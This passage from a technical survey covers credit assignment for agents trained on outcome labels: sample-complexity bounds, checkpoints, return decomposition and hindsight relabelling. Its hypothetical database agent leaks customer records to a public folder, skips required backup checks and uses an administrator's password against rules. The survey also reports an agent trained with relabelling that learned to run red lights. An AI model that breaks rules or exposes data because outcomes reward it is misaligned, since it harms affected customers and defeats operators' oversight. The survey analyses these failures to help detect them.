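The example in their proof shows where the extra factor comes from. An agent takes H steps in a fixed order, choosing between two actions at each. One action has a reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2. The label is either H or 0, drawn at random so that its average equals the true total reward. The environment is predictable, and the recorded agent tries both actions equally often, but the learner gets only one label per episode for H separate choices. That label varies randomly by as much as the highest possible total, while each choice shifts its average by only Δ.

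### When every step has to be right

When we add up rewards, we assume that a good step has value even if another step is bad. But in a strict proof, one wrong step invalidates the whole proof, so the label is the product of the step scores, where each step scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Ren and Xie show that this change can make learning from outcomes practically impossible. In their example, the agent again chooses between two actions at each of H steps, but now one action is right and the other is wrong. The recorded agent chooses at random, so it gets every step right with probability 2^(−H). That is about one episode in a million with 20 steps, and one in a billion with 30. Every other episode is labelled 0, whether the agent got one step wrong or all of them. Each 0 rules out only one of the 2^H possible sequences.

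They prove that after n such episodes, any learner's policy can fall short of the best success rate by an average of at least ¼ × (1 − n × 2^(1−H)). To guarantee an average shortfall below one eighth, a learner needs more than 2^(H−2) episodes, which is about 262,000 for H = 20 steps and 268 million for H = 30. With a correct process label on every step, one episode would be enough, because wherever the agent chose the wrong action, the other one must be right.

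Coverage of single steps is excellent in this example (C = 2), but the theorem of Jia and colleagues doesn't apply, because the label is not a sum of rewards for states and actions. The state contains only the step number, not whether the agent has already made a mistake. If the state included that too, the label would be an ordinary reward for the last step. But the recorded agent would almost never reach the last step without a mistake, so C would rise to 2^H, and the learner would still need an enormous number of episodes, now because of poor coverage.

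Ren and Xie also define a coefficient, κ, that compares how much two candidate reward functions differ step by step with how much their outcomes differ. The higher κ is, the more episodes their method needs. In the two-action example, κ is 1 if the label is the sum of the scores. If the label is their product, κ is H × 2^(H−1), which is 5,120 for ten steps (H = 10).

These numbers assume that the recorded agent guesses. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step would complete a 30-step task in 21% of its episodes. In this example, the learner would need only one success to see a complete correct sequence. Outcome labels are therefore least useful for tasks the agent hardly ever completes.

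### Letting the learner choose its episodes

A learner that can run new episodes isn't limited to the coverage it is given. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) measure an environment's difficulty by its coverability, the value of C that the best possible set of records would give. With total rewards scaled between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to coverability × H³/ε², multiplied by a term for the complexity of the candidate functions. This is within about a factor of H of what a comparable method needs with step rewards.

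The learner has to explore carefully, though. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the agent chooses between actions a and b at the second. The first step always gives a reward of 0.20, and the second gives 0.20 for a and 0.19 for b. Now suppose the learner wrongly estimates that the first step gives 0 and the second gives 0.38 for a and 0.39 for b. The true rewards and the estimates both total 0.39 for an episode with b. A learner with these estimates will keep choosing b, so it will never see the episode with a that would correct them. Chen and colleagues avoid this by estimating rewards and values together and favoring the most optimistic estimates that fit the data, which leads the learner to try actions that might be better.

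They also describe a problem in which even a learner that explores well needs exponentially more episodes with outcome labels than with step rewards. It has only two steps. Nature picks a secret direction v from a large set of directions in a d-dimensional space, and the agent tries to guess it. The product a·v measures how close a guess a is to v. It is 1 for the right guess and at most 2/3 for any other direction in the set. The average rewards are:

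- first step: [max(0, a·v − 2/3) + a·v + 1] / 3
- second step: [1 − a·v] / 3

The two a·v terms cancel in the total, leaving [2 + max(0, a·v − 2/3)] / 3. This equals 7/9 for the right guess and 2/3 for every wrong guess, however close. With step rewards, a learner can use the second reward to see how close each guess was and find v in about d²/ε² episodes. If it sees only the total, it has to try the directions one at a time, and in 100 dimensions the set can contain more than 600 million of them.

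This is consistent with the positive result because each direction leads to a different state, so the coverability is as large as the number of directions and the general bound is useless here with either kind of feedback. Step rewards help because they have a simple structure that the learner can exploit, and summing them destroys that structure. The exact cancellation is artificial, but the example shows that short episodes alone don't make outcome labels informative.

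### How far back an outcome label reaches

Emadi asks a question closer to an investigator's: can a set of outcomes show whether step t was right or wrong? The two hypotheses agree on everything except step t. They lead to different probabilities for the state just after that step, and the difference between these is the chi-squared divergence,

Δ² = Σ (P(z) − Q(z))² / Q(z),

where P and Q are the probabilities of each state z under the two hypotheses. The remaining H − t steps work in the same way under both. Each of them blurs the difference, because different states can lead to the same next state. If at most a fraction η of the divergence survives each step, at most η^(H−t) × Δ² is left when the episode ends.

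To tell two distributions apart reliably, one needs a number of samples at least roughly equal to 1 divided by their divergence. This gives

n ≥ 1 / (η^(H−t) × Δ²).

Rearranging gives η^(H−t) ≥ 1/(nΔ²). Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1/η) then gives the greatest distance from the end at which n outcomes can still reveal a faulty step:

H − t ≤ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

Emadi calls the right-hand side the critical horizon. The full formula also includes the acceptable error rate, which usually changes the result by only a few steps. With a million episodes and Δ² = 0.1, the numerator is ln(100,000), or about 11.5. The horizon is then about 109 steps if η is 0.9 (a denominator of 0.105) and about 32 steps if η is 0.7 (a denominator of 0.357).

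| Episodes (Δ² = 0.1) | η = 0.9 | η = 0.7 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 66 steps | 19 steps | 10 steps |
| 1 million | 109 steps | 32 steps | 17 steps |
| 100 million | 153 steps | 45 steps | 23 steps |

Collecting 100 times as many episodes extends the horizon by only 44 steps when η is 0.9 and by 13 when it is 0.7. The formula gives an upper limit, and a step within the horizon may still be impossible to judge, because η is the largest fraction of the information that can survive each step and the actual loss may be greater. In Emadi's simulations, accuracy fell to chance at or before the predicted distance. Estimating η and Δ² from data is still largely future work, so the horizons of 109 and 32 steps illustrate the formula and don't describe any real agent.

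A signal can fade for two reasons. The first is that later steps repair early mistakes and spoil early successes. Suppose an agent is either on track or off track, has a 5% chance of switching at each step, and succeeds if it ends on track. Then η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. Being on track rather than off track 50 steps before the end raises the probability of success by 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percentage point.

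The second is that mistakes are permanent and the agent makes so many of them that a good early step rarely leads to success. If the agent guesses between two actions at each step, half of the episodes still on track go wrong each time. Here η is 0.5, so each additional step doubles the required number of episodes, as in Ren and Xie's example. This kind of fading depends on how good the agent is. If only 1% of episodes went wrong at each step, being on track 50 steps before the end would raise the probability of success by about 61 percentage points. A step that looks irrelevant in a weak agent's records may therefore be decisive for a better agent.

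### Reruns and checkpoints

Running the agent several times from the same point can help, but Emadi shows that it helps less if the results are correlated. With a correlation of ρ between any two reruns, W reruns are equivalent to only W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, ten reruns are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones and 500 to about 5, and the limit is 1/ρ = 5. In a test with a language model on school mathematics, the correlation was about 0.49, and additional reruns stopped helping at the equivalent of 2.2 independent ones. Even a fivefold increase in the equivalent number of independent reruns extends the critical horizon by only about 15 steps when η is 0.9.

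Migrations from the same backup have correlated results because they share the backup's age. In the database example the correlation is about 0.19, so if the company wants to estimate its overall failure rate, any number of reruns from one backup is worth at most about five fresh episodes. If it wants to estimate the probability of success from that particular backup, the reruns are independent, and 500 reruns count as 500 separate observations. Reruns are therefore better suited to investigating a specific episode than to learning about steps in general, provided that the company can restore the exact state.

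Checkpoints are a stronger remedy. A checkpoint is an assessment of the work partway through, such as a comparison of record counts after the agent has copied half of the tables. The signal from a step then fades only until the next checkpoint. If it fades at the same rate everywhere, even spacing is best because it minimizes the longest gap, and the step at the start of that gap is the hardest to judge. With m evenly spaced checkpoints, the longest gap is H/(m + 1), rounded up. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checkpoints, even spacing reduced the worst error by 40–47% compared with other arrangements.

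Emadi's example is a factory that makes computer chips in 50 stages, with η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2. According to the formula, the factory would need at least 13,700 wafers to judge the earliest stage from the final test alone, but only about 240 if it added an inspection after stage 25. At $10 per wafer for the final test and $50 for the inspection, the minimum cost would fall from about $137,000 to $14,000.

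If the signal fades faster in some places than in others, it is best to put each checkpoint as late as the number of episodes allows. In an example with 50 contacts between a company and a customer, the signal loses 40% at each early contact and 5% at each later one, so the single checkpoint belongs at contact 16 instead of halfway. The number of checkpoints has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the process to keep the number of episodes needed from growing exponentially.

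### What the recorded states add

The learner in Emadi's paper can see every state in the record, but the bound counts only the information from the outcomes. Using the states can greatly change the number of episodes needed. For the agent with a 5% chance of switching between on track and off track at each step, a learner could compare the final results of episodes that were on track 50 steps before the end with those that were off track. It would need about 340,000 episodes for the half-percentage-point difference to reach three standard errors.

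A learner that also uses the states can measure separately how each step affects the next. It counts how often an agent that is on track at one step is still on track at the next, does the same for agents that are off track, and multiplies the effects together. With 1,000 episodes, its estimate of the half-point difference would have a standard error of about 11% of that difference. For a given relative precision, the number of episodes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, rather than exponentially.

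This works only if the record includes whether the agent is on track, the same states recur in many episodes, and the next state depends only on the current one. If the state is the whole transcript, it never recurs, so someone first has to find a good way to summarize it. If the summary leaves out whether the work is on track, the learner again has only the outcomes to learn from.

The example also helps reconcile Emadi's result with that of Jia and colleagues. Emadi attributes the difference to coverage, which gets exponentially worse with length in processes where any step may fail. This is true when every step has to be right. But an agent that moves on and off track at random provides good coverage of both states, and the outcome signal still fades exponentially. Both results hold in that case because they concern different tasks. A learner can find a nearly optimal policy without identifying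 a decision worth half a percentage point of success, because ignoring it loses at most that much. An investigator who has only the outcomes needs hundreds of thousands of episodes to tell whether that step went wrong.

### When the starting condition varies

Jia and colleagues, and Ren and Xie, both assume that every episode begins in the same state, which isn't true of migrations or of most work that companies give to agents. If the record includes the starting state, this is easy to fix by treating the choice of start as an extra first step that the environment takes by chance, which makes the episode one step longer. Later states must still contain whatever matters about the start, such as the age of the backup.

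The records then have to cover the starts too. If 1% of the backups in the records are stale but 20% of a new customer's are, the ratio that defines C can become 20 times as large. Chen and colleagues allow for random starts in environments where each action has one fixed result. They calculate coverability separately for each start and take the average, which is never lower than the coverability of the whole mixture.

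If the record leaves out the starting conditions, the measured effect of a decision is diluted. The figure of 255 episodes at the beginning of this section is for a company that doesn't know its backups' ages. If it knew them, it could compare only the episodes with stale backups, where checking reduces failures from 70% to 10%. It would need about 15 of these, or 75 episodes in all. With only 1% of backups stale, it would need about 1,500 episodes if it knew their ages and about 50,600 if it didn't, because checking would reduce failures across all episodes by only 0.6 percentage points.

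### Faint signals from unsafe steps

In all these cases, the signal from a step weakens because the step has less influence on the outcome. If only the outcome matters, this does little harm, because a step that is nearly impossible to detect also hardly changes the agent's chance of success.

For safety failures, collecting more outcome labels often doesn't help. Suppose that at step 10 of a 60-step migration, the agent copies customer records to a public folder, and at step 12 it deletes them. Anyone could have downloaded the records in between, but the final database is the same as if they had never been copied. In Emadi's terms, the two hypotheses give the same probabilities for every state from step 12 onward, so the divergence is zero and no number of outcome labels is enough to tell them apart.

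More reruns would not help, because they would also give the same results. A checkpoint at step 30 would show the database in order, and one at step 11 could show the public folder only if its designer had thought to look for one. The company could also change the outcome label so that an episode counts as a failure if the agent exposed customer data at any point, but someone would have to examine the agent's steps to apply that label.

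## Can the final result be divided among the steps that produced it?

Return decomposition takes an episode's single label, its total reward or return, and divides it into a share for each step. Developers mainly use these shares for training, because an agent tends to learn faster when each action has its own reward. An investigator might also want to read them as credit and blame. That requires much more accurate shares, because shares that are good enough for training can still be wrong about which step caused a failure.

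### Crediting each step with the change in a prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, developed the best-known method. They train a neural network to predict the final result from the part of the episode that has already happened. The network updates its prediction after every step, and the step's share is the change:

share of step t = ĝ(steps 0 to t) − ĝ(steps 0 to t − 1)

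Here ĝ is the predicted result, set to 0 before the first step. The shares form a telescoping sum, so they add up to the last prediction. If that prediction differs from the real result, RUDDER adds the difference at the end as a correction.

Suppose the database agent always starts by opening a log that shows the backup's date. It then checks the backup half the time, whatever the date. A perfect predictor would start at 0.88, the agent's overall success rate, and its next prediction would reflect both the date and the decision:

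| Backup | Check | New prediction | Share of the step | Advantage of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | made | 0.95 | +0.07 | 0 |
| Current | skipped | 0.95 | +0.07 | 0 |
| Stale | made | 0.9 | +0.02 | +0.3 |
| Stale | skipped | 0.3 | −0.58 | −0.3 |

If the agent skips the check on a stale backup and gets lucky, the prediction might rise to 0.5 halfway through the migration and to 1 at the end. The shares are then 0.88, −0.58, +0.2 and +0.5, which add up to 1. The negative share reflects the bad decision, which the outcome label would not show because the migration succeeded.

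However, checking a stale backup gets a smaller share than skipping the check on a current one, although checking was the better choice and skipping broke a rule. This happens because the ideal share that Arjona-Medina and colleagues derive, Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), equals the advantage of the current action plus the luck of the transition that led to the current state. Finding a stale date is bad luck worth −0.28, and checking adds 0.3, which leaves a share of +0.02. Comparing shares is therefore a fair way to judge decisions only when the shares belong to different actions in the same state. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the average ideal shares then differ by exactly as much as the advantages do.

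Ideal shares speed up learning because the later shares average zero after every step, so a learner can judge an action by its average immediate share without waiting for the chance events that follow. In principle, training also works with shares that aren't ideal. As long as they add up to the true result in every episode, the best policy stays the same, and a poor predictor only makes it slower to find.

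Dividing the result among steps is difficult partly because later states often contain evidence of earlier achievements. If an agent needs a key to open a door, a network can predict success from the agent's possession of the key, without learning anything about the step in which the agent picked it up. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They address it by giving the network the differences between consecutive states. The key then appears in the input only when the agent picks it up, and the network has to store that event to predict the result.

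The RUDDER paper tested the method on small artificial tasks and Atari games. In one artificial task, an agent made 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two mattered. The right opening lost 50 points immediately and earned 150 at the end, while any other opening earned 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER solved the task after about 1,050 episodes on average. A standard method that passes rewards back from step to step needed about 187,000, and the best of the other methods needed about 36,000.

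The results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. Adding RUDDER to a standard training method raised final scores in 29 games and lowered them in 23. It helped most when rewards came late. In Bowling, where points arrive only after the whole turn, RUDDER credited the actions that steered the ball, and the average score rose from 56 to 192. In Hero, the score fell from 32,383 to 15,068, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute to spurious rewards from the predictor.

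### Fitting step rewards to the total

Another approach, which Jia and colleagues also use, is to estimate a fixed reward for each action in each state, so that the rewards in an episode add up to its result. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to do this. In the formulas below, R is the result of an episode with T steps, and r̂(s, a) is the estimated reward for action a in state s.

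- **Least squares** minimizes the average of (R − Σ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))² over the recorded episodes, where the sum covers all T steps.
- **Uniform redistribution** sets r̂(s, a) to the average result of all episodes that contain action a in state s.
- **Randomized return decomposition** picks K of the T steps at random and minimizes the average of (R − (T/K) × Σ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))², where the sum covers only those K steps.

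Least squares fits the episode totals directly, but the learner has to process a whole episode to use a single label. There are far fewer labels than steps, so many different sets of rewards may fit. Uniform redistribution is simple and needs no trained reward model, but it treats every step in an episode as equally responsible, so a harmless step that happens mainly in failed episodes will look harmful.

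The randomized method is a compromise. Ren and colleagues prove that its error equals the least-squares error plus a penalty for uneven rewards within an episode:

penalty = T² × (variance of r̂ within the episode) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

This is averaged over episodes. If K = T, the penalty disappears and the method is the same as least squares. If K = 1 and all episodes have the same length, the best solution is uniform redistribution, which gives each step the episode's result divided by T.

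The penalty can make a single mistake look much less harmful than it is. Suppose episodes have 1,000 steps, and a rare mistake at one step lowers the result by 1. The other steps have no effect and also occur in episodes without the mistake. Least squares would give the mistake a reward of about −1. With K = 64, a random sample includes the mistake only 6.4% of the time, and when it does, the method multiplies the mistake's reward by 1,000/64, or about 15.6. The reward that fits best is therefore about −0.064. The mistake still stands out from the other steps, but its estimated effect is only about one-sixteenth of its true effect.

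This smoothing helped training. Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to walk or run for up to 1,000 steps and received their total score only at the end. With K = 64, it generally did better than RUDDER and uniform redistribution. A version without the penalty did worse in most tasks.

In *Latent Reward*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to make the fitting problem easier. They give GPT-4o a description of the task and ask it to write code that converts each state into a few relevant measurements. They then fit the step rewards to these measurements by least squares. For a humanoid robot that has to stand up, the code replaced 376 numbers with about six, including measures of height and stability. These had an average correlation of 0.49 with the true step reward, compared with 0.20 for the original numbers.

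On some tasks, agents trained this way did better than agents trained with the true step rewards. Qu and colleagues think this is because the generated measurements cover things the true rewards leave out, such as stability. If so, the estimated rewards were useful partly because they differed from the true ones. An agent's good performance is therefore weak evidence that the shares used to train it were correct.

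### Shares for language models

A language model can provide its own predictions. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to the reasoning that a model writes before it answers a question. The method splits the reasoning into segments. After each segment, it measures how likely the model is to produce the correct answer and a reference solution, and it credits the segment with the change in that likelihood. This doesn't require the model to generate any additional text.

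A small model trained with RREDCoT did better on four of five sets of mathematics problems than one trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, which gives every part of the reasoning the same credit. It scored 90.8% against 85.0% on the 2024 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, but 58.3% against 60.0% on the 2025 problems. Training with RREDCoT took 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power.

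RREDCoT needs a reference solution, and Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that its estimates could become meaningless if a problem has several very different solutions. A good step towards a different solution can make the reference solution less likely, so it would look like a mistake. This is a serious limitation for agents because there are usually many acceptable ways to repair a program or migrate a database.

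Other recent methods estimate progress or influence. *T2SPO* (2026) predicts how far an agent is from finishing, based on the lengths of earlier successful runs, and credits each step by the change in that distance. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's attention to estimate how strongly later steps drew on earlier ones, then uses the outcome to help determine whether each step's reward is positive or negative.

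Both methods have drawbacks as a guide to blame. Skipping a required check could bring an agent closer to finishing, so a measure of remaining distance might count it as progress. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that some common measures of influence, which ignore the correct answer, differ from a step's contribution to the reward. They suspect that attention has the same problem, although AttnSR partly addresses it by using the outcome.

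It may also be enough to divide the result among an episode's subtasks instead of its steps, as *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) does. This raised scores by 11.5 points on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, and by 9.8 points on FrozenLake, a grid puzzle. On two other tasks, whose subtasks were less varied, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

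### Different shares with the same total

Even with unlimited data, a learner could not determine which division of the result is the true one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the exact returns of all possible episodes determine the step rewards only up to potential shaping. Rewards for transitions that no episode can reach also remain unknown.

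Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The general formula also discounts Φ(s′). If the potential is zero at the start and the end of an episode, all the added terms cancel and the total reward stays the same. Some developers deliberately keep the total fixed in this way. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) rewards a turn in a conversation for raising the potential, and gives the last turn the final result minus the rewards already given.

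In the simplest example, which has two steps, rewards of (0, 1) and (1, 0) both add up to 1. A potential of 1 in the middle state turns the first pair into the second, because the first step gains 1 by entering that state and the second step loses 1 by leaving it.

Suppose the first step is to connect to a server and the second is to copy a database, which the agent can do well or badly. The connection always works, and only the copy affects the result:

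| Potential of the middle state | Connect | Copy well | Copy badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the true rewards) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

In every row, an episode with a good copy totals 1 and one with a bad copy totals 0. But with a potential of −1, the harmless connection in a failed episode gets −1 and the bad copy gets +1. No number of outcome labels could rule out this division, because it gives the right total for every episode.

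The best policy is the same in every row, because copying well is always better than copying badly by exactly 1. The potential shifts the rewards of all actions in the middle state by the same amount, and the reward for the step that leads there offsets the shift. But an investigator who looks for the lowest share in a failed episode can easily pick the wrong step.

Recovering the true step rewards would not solve the investigator's problem either. When the only reward is a success label at the end, every step before the last has a true reward of zero. These rewards show when the agent receives its reward, but not which decision led to it.

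### When the division is unique

Advantages are a better target because potential shaping doesn't change them. If the agent copies well half the time, the second step's average share is 0.5, −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the row of the table. Subtracting this average gives +0.5 for a good copy and −0.5 for a bad one in every row. Connecting has an advantage of zero because the agent had no alternative. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that, for episodes of a fixed length, potential-shaping terms are exactly the rewards that have zero advantage under every policy.

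Pan and Schölkopf use this kind of averaging to obtain a unique decomposition. For an episode with one mark at the end, their method looks for a starting value V̂, advantages Â and luck terms B̂ that minimize the average of

(R − V̂(s₀) − Σ Â(sₜ, aₜ) − Σ B̂(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁))²

under two conditions:

- Σₐ π(a | s) Â(s, a) = 0 in every state s, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a. The advantages average to zero over the agent's choices.
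- Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) B̂(s, a, s′) = 0 for every state s and action a, where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. The luck terms average to zero over what chance might bring.

The true starting values, advantages and luck terms provably solve this problem, and they are the only solution if the recorded policy has some chance of reaching every possible transition. The recorded policy doesn't have to be the one under examination, so one agent's records can be used to work out another agent's advantages.

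The answer is unique. If two decompositions both fit every episode, the differences between their terms must add up to zero over each complete episode. At any point partway through an episode, the two conditions make the later differences average to zero over everything that could still happen, so the earlier ones must already add up to zero. Since this holds at every point, each action's difference and the luck difference that follows it must also add up to zero. Averaging over luck then shows that both are zero.

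Without this coverage, the answer is not unique. In the records, the database agent that never checks has a success rate of 0.3 when the backup is stale. For an agent that checks half the time, this implies only that V̂ + Â(skip) = 0.3. A starting value of 0.6 and an advantage of −0.3 satisfy both this equation and the averaging conditions, and imply that checking succeeds 90% of the time. A starting value of 0.3 and an advantage of 0 also satisfy them, but imply that checking makes no difference.

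The second condition is also hard to enforce in practice, because the probability of each next state is rarely known. Pan and Schölkopf train a separate model to estimate it. If that model is wrong, the method may mistake luck for skill or the reverse. The theorem also doesn't establish how many episodes a learner needs.

### Steps that only correlate with the result

A prediction changes when the network receives new evidence about the result, even if the step that provided the evidence did not affect it. For example, the database agent copies stale backups to folder B and current ones to folder A, which is harmless. If the records omit the backup's date, the choice of folder B is the first sign that the backup is stale. An accurate network's prediction would then drop from 0.88 to 0.6, so RUDDER would give the choice a share of −0.28.

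More episodes of the same kind would only make the predictor more confident. The company needs a few episodes in which the agent puts stale backups in folder A or current ones in folder B, which is the same coverage that the uniqueness theorem requires.

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) tries to identify causes more directly. The method counts how often each part of the state changes after each action. If that rate varies between actions by more than chance, the method treats that part as under the agent's control and concentrates credit on the decisions that affect it. In a simulated watch-repair business, one decision at the start determined a result that arrived 50 steps later. In all 20 runs, the method correctly identified which parts of the state the agent controlled. It learned to make the right decision after an average of 1,532 episodes, compared with 3,327 for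 RUDDER.

This test works when a state consists of a few numbers, but not for the long text records of a language-model agent. For an agent that uses simulated apps, Selvakumar replaces it with a simple rule that picks out only the tool calls that change something. The success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.8%, but the difference could be due to chance because each method had only one training run. The rule would also miss some safety problems. It would not pick out when an agent reads a confidential file, because reading changes nothing, or when it skips a check, because there is no tool call to pick out.

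### Rule violations that don't affect the result

Even if a company knew the exact advantage of every action, skipping the required check and making it would both have an advantage of zero when the backup is current. Copying customer records to a public folder and deleting them two steps later would also have an advantage of zero if it had no effect on the migration. A perfect decomposition would assign these steps no blame because it measures only their effect on the expected result. Dividing a verdict on the episode's safety among the steps would require someone to supply that verdict first.

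A violation that makes success more likely gets positive credit. Suppose the agent has skipped the check on a stale backup, which leaves it with a 0.3 probability of success. It then finds an administrator's password and uses it, against company rules, to fetch a fresh copy from another server. If this raises the probability of success to 0.9 and the agent rarely does it, the advantage is close to +0.6. Training on only an outcome label would spread the credit for a successful migration over all the steps. An accurate decomposition would concentrate the credit on the use of the password, so the agent could learn to break the rule from fewer episodes.

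## What can be learned by relabelling an episode in hindsight?

Return decomposition keeps an episode's label and divides it among the steps. Hindsight methods instead use what happened in the episode to reconsider what it is an example of, whether it is worth imitating, or how much credit an action deserves. They can make failures useful for training that would otherwise teach an agent very little, but they can also remove the evidence that something went wrong.

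### Changing the goal after the episode

Hindsight relabelling treats an episode that missed its goal as a successful attempt at what it did achieve. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. A standard learning algorithm learns only that the shot failed, but with relabelling it can also learn that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

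The method needs a policy that takes a goal as an input alongside the state, and a rule for finding a goal that a given state satisfies. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a goal and run an episode.
2. Store every step with the reward it earned for that goal.
3. Pick one or more goals that the episode did achieve, such as its final state.
4. Recalculate the rewards for those goals and store every step again.
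5. Train the agent on a random sample of the stored steps.

Suppose the state is a row of three bits and each action flips one of them. An action gets a reward of 0 if it produces the goal and −1 otherwise. The agent starts at 000 with the goal 111, flips the first bit and then the third, and stops at 101. Its rewards are −1 and −1, which don't show whether either flip was useful. If the goal is then relabelled as 101, the rewards become −1 and 0, so the agent learns a way to get from 000 to 101. In tests by Andrychowicz and colleagues, a standard agent solved this problem with up to 13 bits, and the same agent with relabelling solved it with up to 50 bits, which have more than a quadrillion possible states.

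Relabelling is valid here because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds to its actions. For example, flipping the third bit has the same effect whatever the agent was trying to achieve.

### When luck chooses the goal

If chance affects the result, relabelling sets the goal after the chance events are known. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, show how badly this can mislead an agent. They give the agent an extra action that moves it to a random state and freezes it there for the rest of the episode.

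With 100 possible states, a jump to a random state reaches any particular goal 1% of the time. But relabelling can make the state where the agent lands the goal, so that the jump counts as a success. If half of the training examples use the original goals and half use the achieved ones, the jump appears to reach its goal in a single step 50.5% of the time. Blier and Ollivier prove that relabelling always overestimates the value of the jump, and in their experiments the agent learned to jump every time.

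The bias from hindsight relabelling provably disappears in deterministic environments, provided that the agent can reach every goal from every start. Luck doesn't affect outcomes in these environments, so the choice of goal can't contain information about it. Many simulated robot tasks are deterministic, which helps explain why relabelling works well on them.

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, calculate the size of the bias. For a relabelled goal g, the examples make the next state s′ look as likely as

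apparent probability of s′ = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a),

where P(g | s′) and P(g | s, a) are the probabilities that relabelling will later pick g, seen from just after the chance event and just before it. In one of their examples, a robot can take a shortcut through an area that stops it 75% of the time. Suppose that it always reaches g if it gets through, and that relabelling uses the final state. The apparent probability of getting through is then 0.25 × 1 / 0.25 = 1. Episodes in which the robot got stuck never have g as their new goal, so the relabelled examples show a perfectly safe shortcut. In a simulated traffic task, an agent trained with ordinary relabelling learned to run red lights.

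To correct the bias, Schramm and colleagues mix the relabelled goals with goals drawn at random, without regard to what happened in the episode. They then give each example the weight

W = P(g | s, a) / [α × P(g | s, a) + (1 − α) × P(g | s′)],

where α is the share of random goals. If α is 0.5 in the shortcut example, the robot gets through in 62.5% of the mixed examples and gets stuck in 37.5%. The weights are 0.4 and 2. Multiplying gives 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25 and 0.375 × 2 = 0.75, which are the true probabilities.

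The agent has to learn the probabilities in this formula from its own experience, but the correction still worked well in tests. When Schramm and colleagues had a simulated robot throw a ball that wind could blow off course, it succeeded 75% of the time with the correction and 55% with ordinary relabelling. On deterministic tasks the two methods did equally well. The proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant, so it doesn't cover cases where relevant information is hidden from the agent, such as the age of a backup.

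In the database example, the bias makes skipping the check look safer than it is. Suppose the company stores each migration twice, once with the original goal of a working database and once with whatever the migration achieved as the goal. Of 100 migrations in which the agent skipped the check on a stale backup, 30 succeed. Those 30 count twice towards the original goal, but the 70 failures count only once because their second copies have a different goal. Skipping therefore appears to succeed in 60 of 130 examples, or 46%, instead of 30%. The same double counting raises the apparent success rate of checking only from 90% to 95%.

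### Goals written in words

A robot's achieved goal may simply be the position of an object. For an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language, relabelling requires a written instruction that fits what the agent did, and developers now use other models to write it.

In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) build a library of written advice that an agent can consult during later tasks. A language model summarizes a failed run and writes a new task for which the agent's behavior would have been right. The agent then attempts the new task, and a grader marks the attempt. About half of the failed runs led to a pass, although the researchers used only 20 or 30 training tasks per benchmark. Relabelling raised the success rate from 56.8% to 61.7% on OSWorld, a set of tasks on ordinary computer software, and from 46.8% to 48.5% on spreadsheet tasks.

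The second attempt also protects against luck, because the new goal is fixed before it begins. A fluke in the first run counts as a success only if the agent can repeat it.

In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) relabel a robot's failures during training. In one example, the robot should put a green container in a bowl but puts a roll of tape there instead. A model that can interpret video watches a failed attempt and writes an instruction that describes it, such as "put the tape in the bowl". It then grades every attempt in the same group against that instruction. With this method, a physical robot's success rate rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for Group Relative Policy Optimization alone.

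Marking the whole group limits the effect of luck. If one of eight attempts put the tape in the bowl by accident, the other seven would probably get a zero. But the group would still have a success rate of at least one in eight, however unlikely the accident was.

### An unsafe failure as a good example

Suppose the database agent skips the check on a stale backup, and the new database lacks the last week of orders. The migration has failed, but a relabelling program could truthfully describe the episode as a successful restoration of last week's copy of the database. The company's rule about checking backups applied to that task too, and the agent broke it. An agent trained on the relabelled episode learns that skipping the check is part of doing the job well.

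This could happen in the system that Ding (2026) describes in *AgentHER*, which turns failed runs on websites and software tools into training examples with new goals. The first stage discards runs with major errors, such as invented observations or catastrophic misuse of a tool. It treats constraint violations as minor errors and keeps those runs, weighted by severity. Two language models must then agree that a run is a good demonstration of the new goal, which must not refer to the original request.

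Models trained on the relabelled examples did 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points better on web tasks than models trained only on successes. Human raters judged 97.1% of the relabelled web examples correct. This figure measures how well the new goals fit the runs, but not whether the agent's behavior was acceptable.

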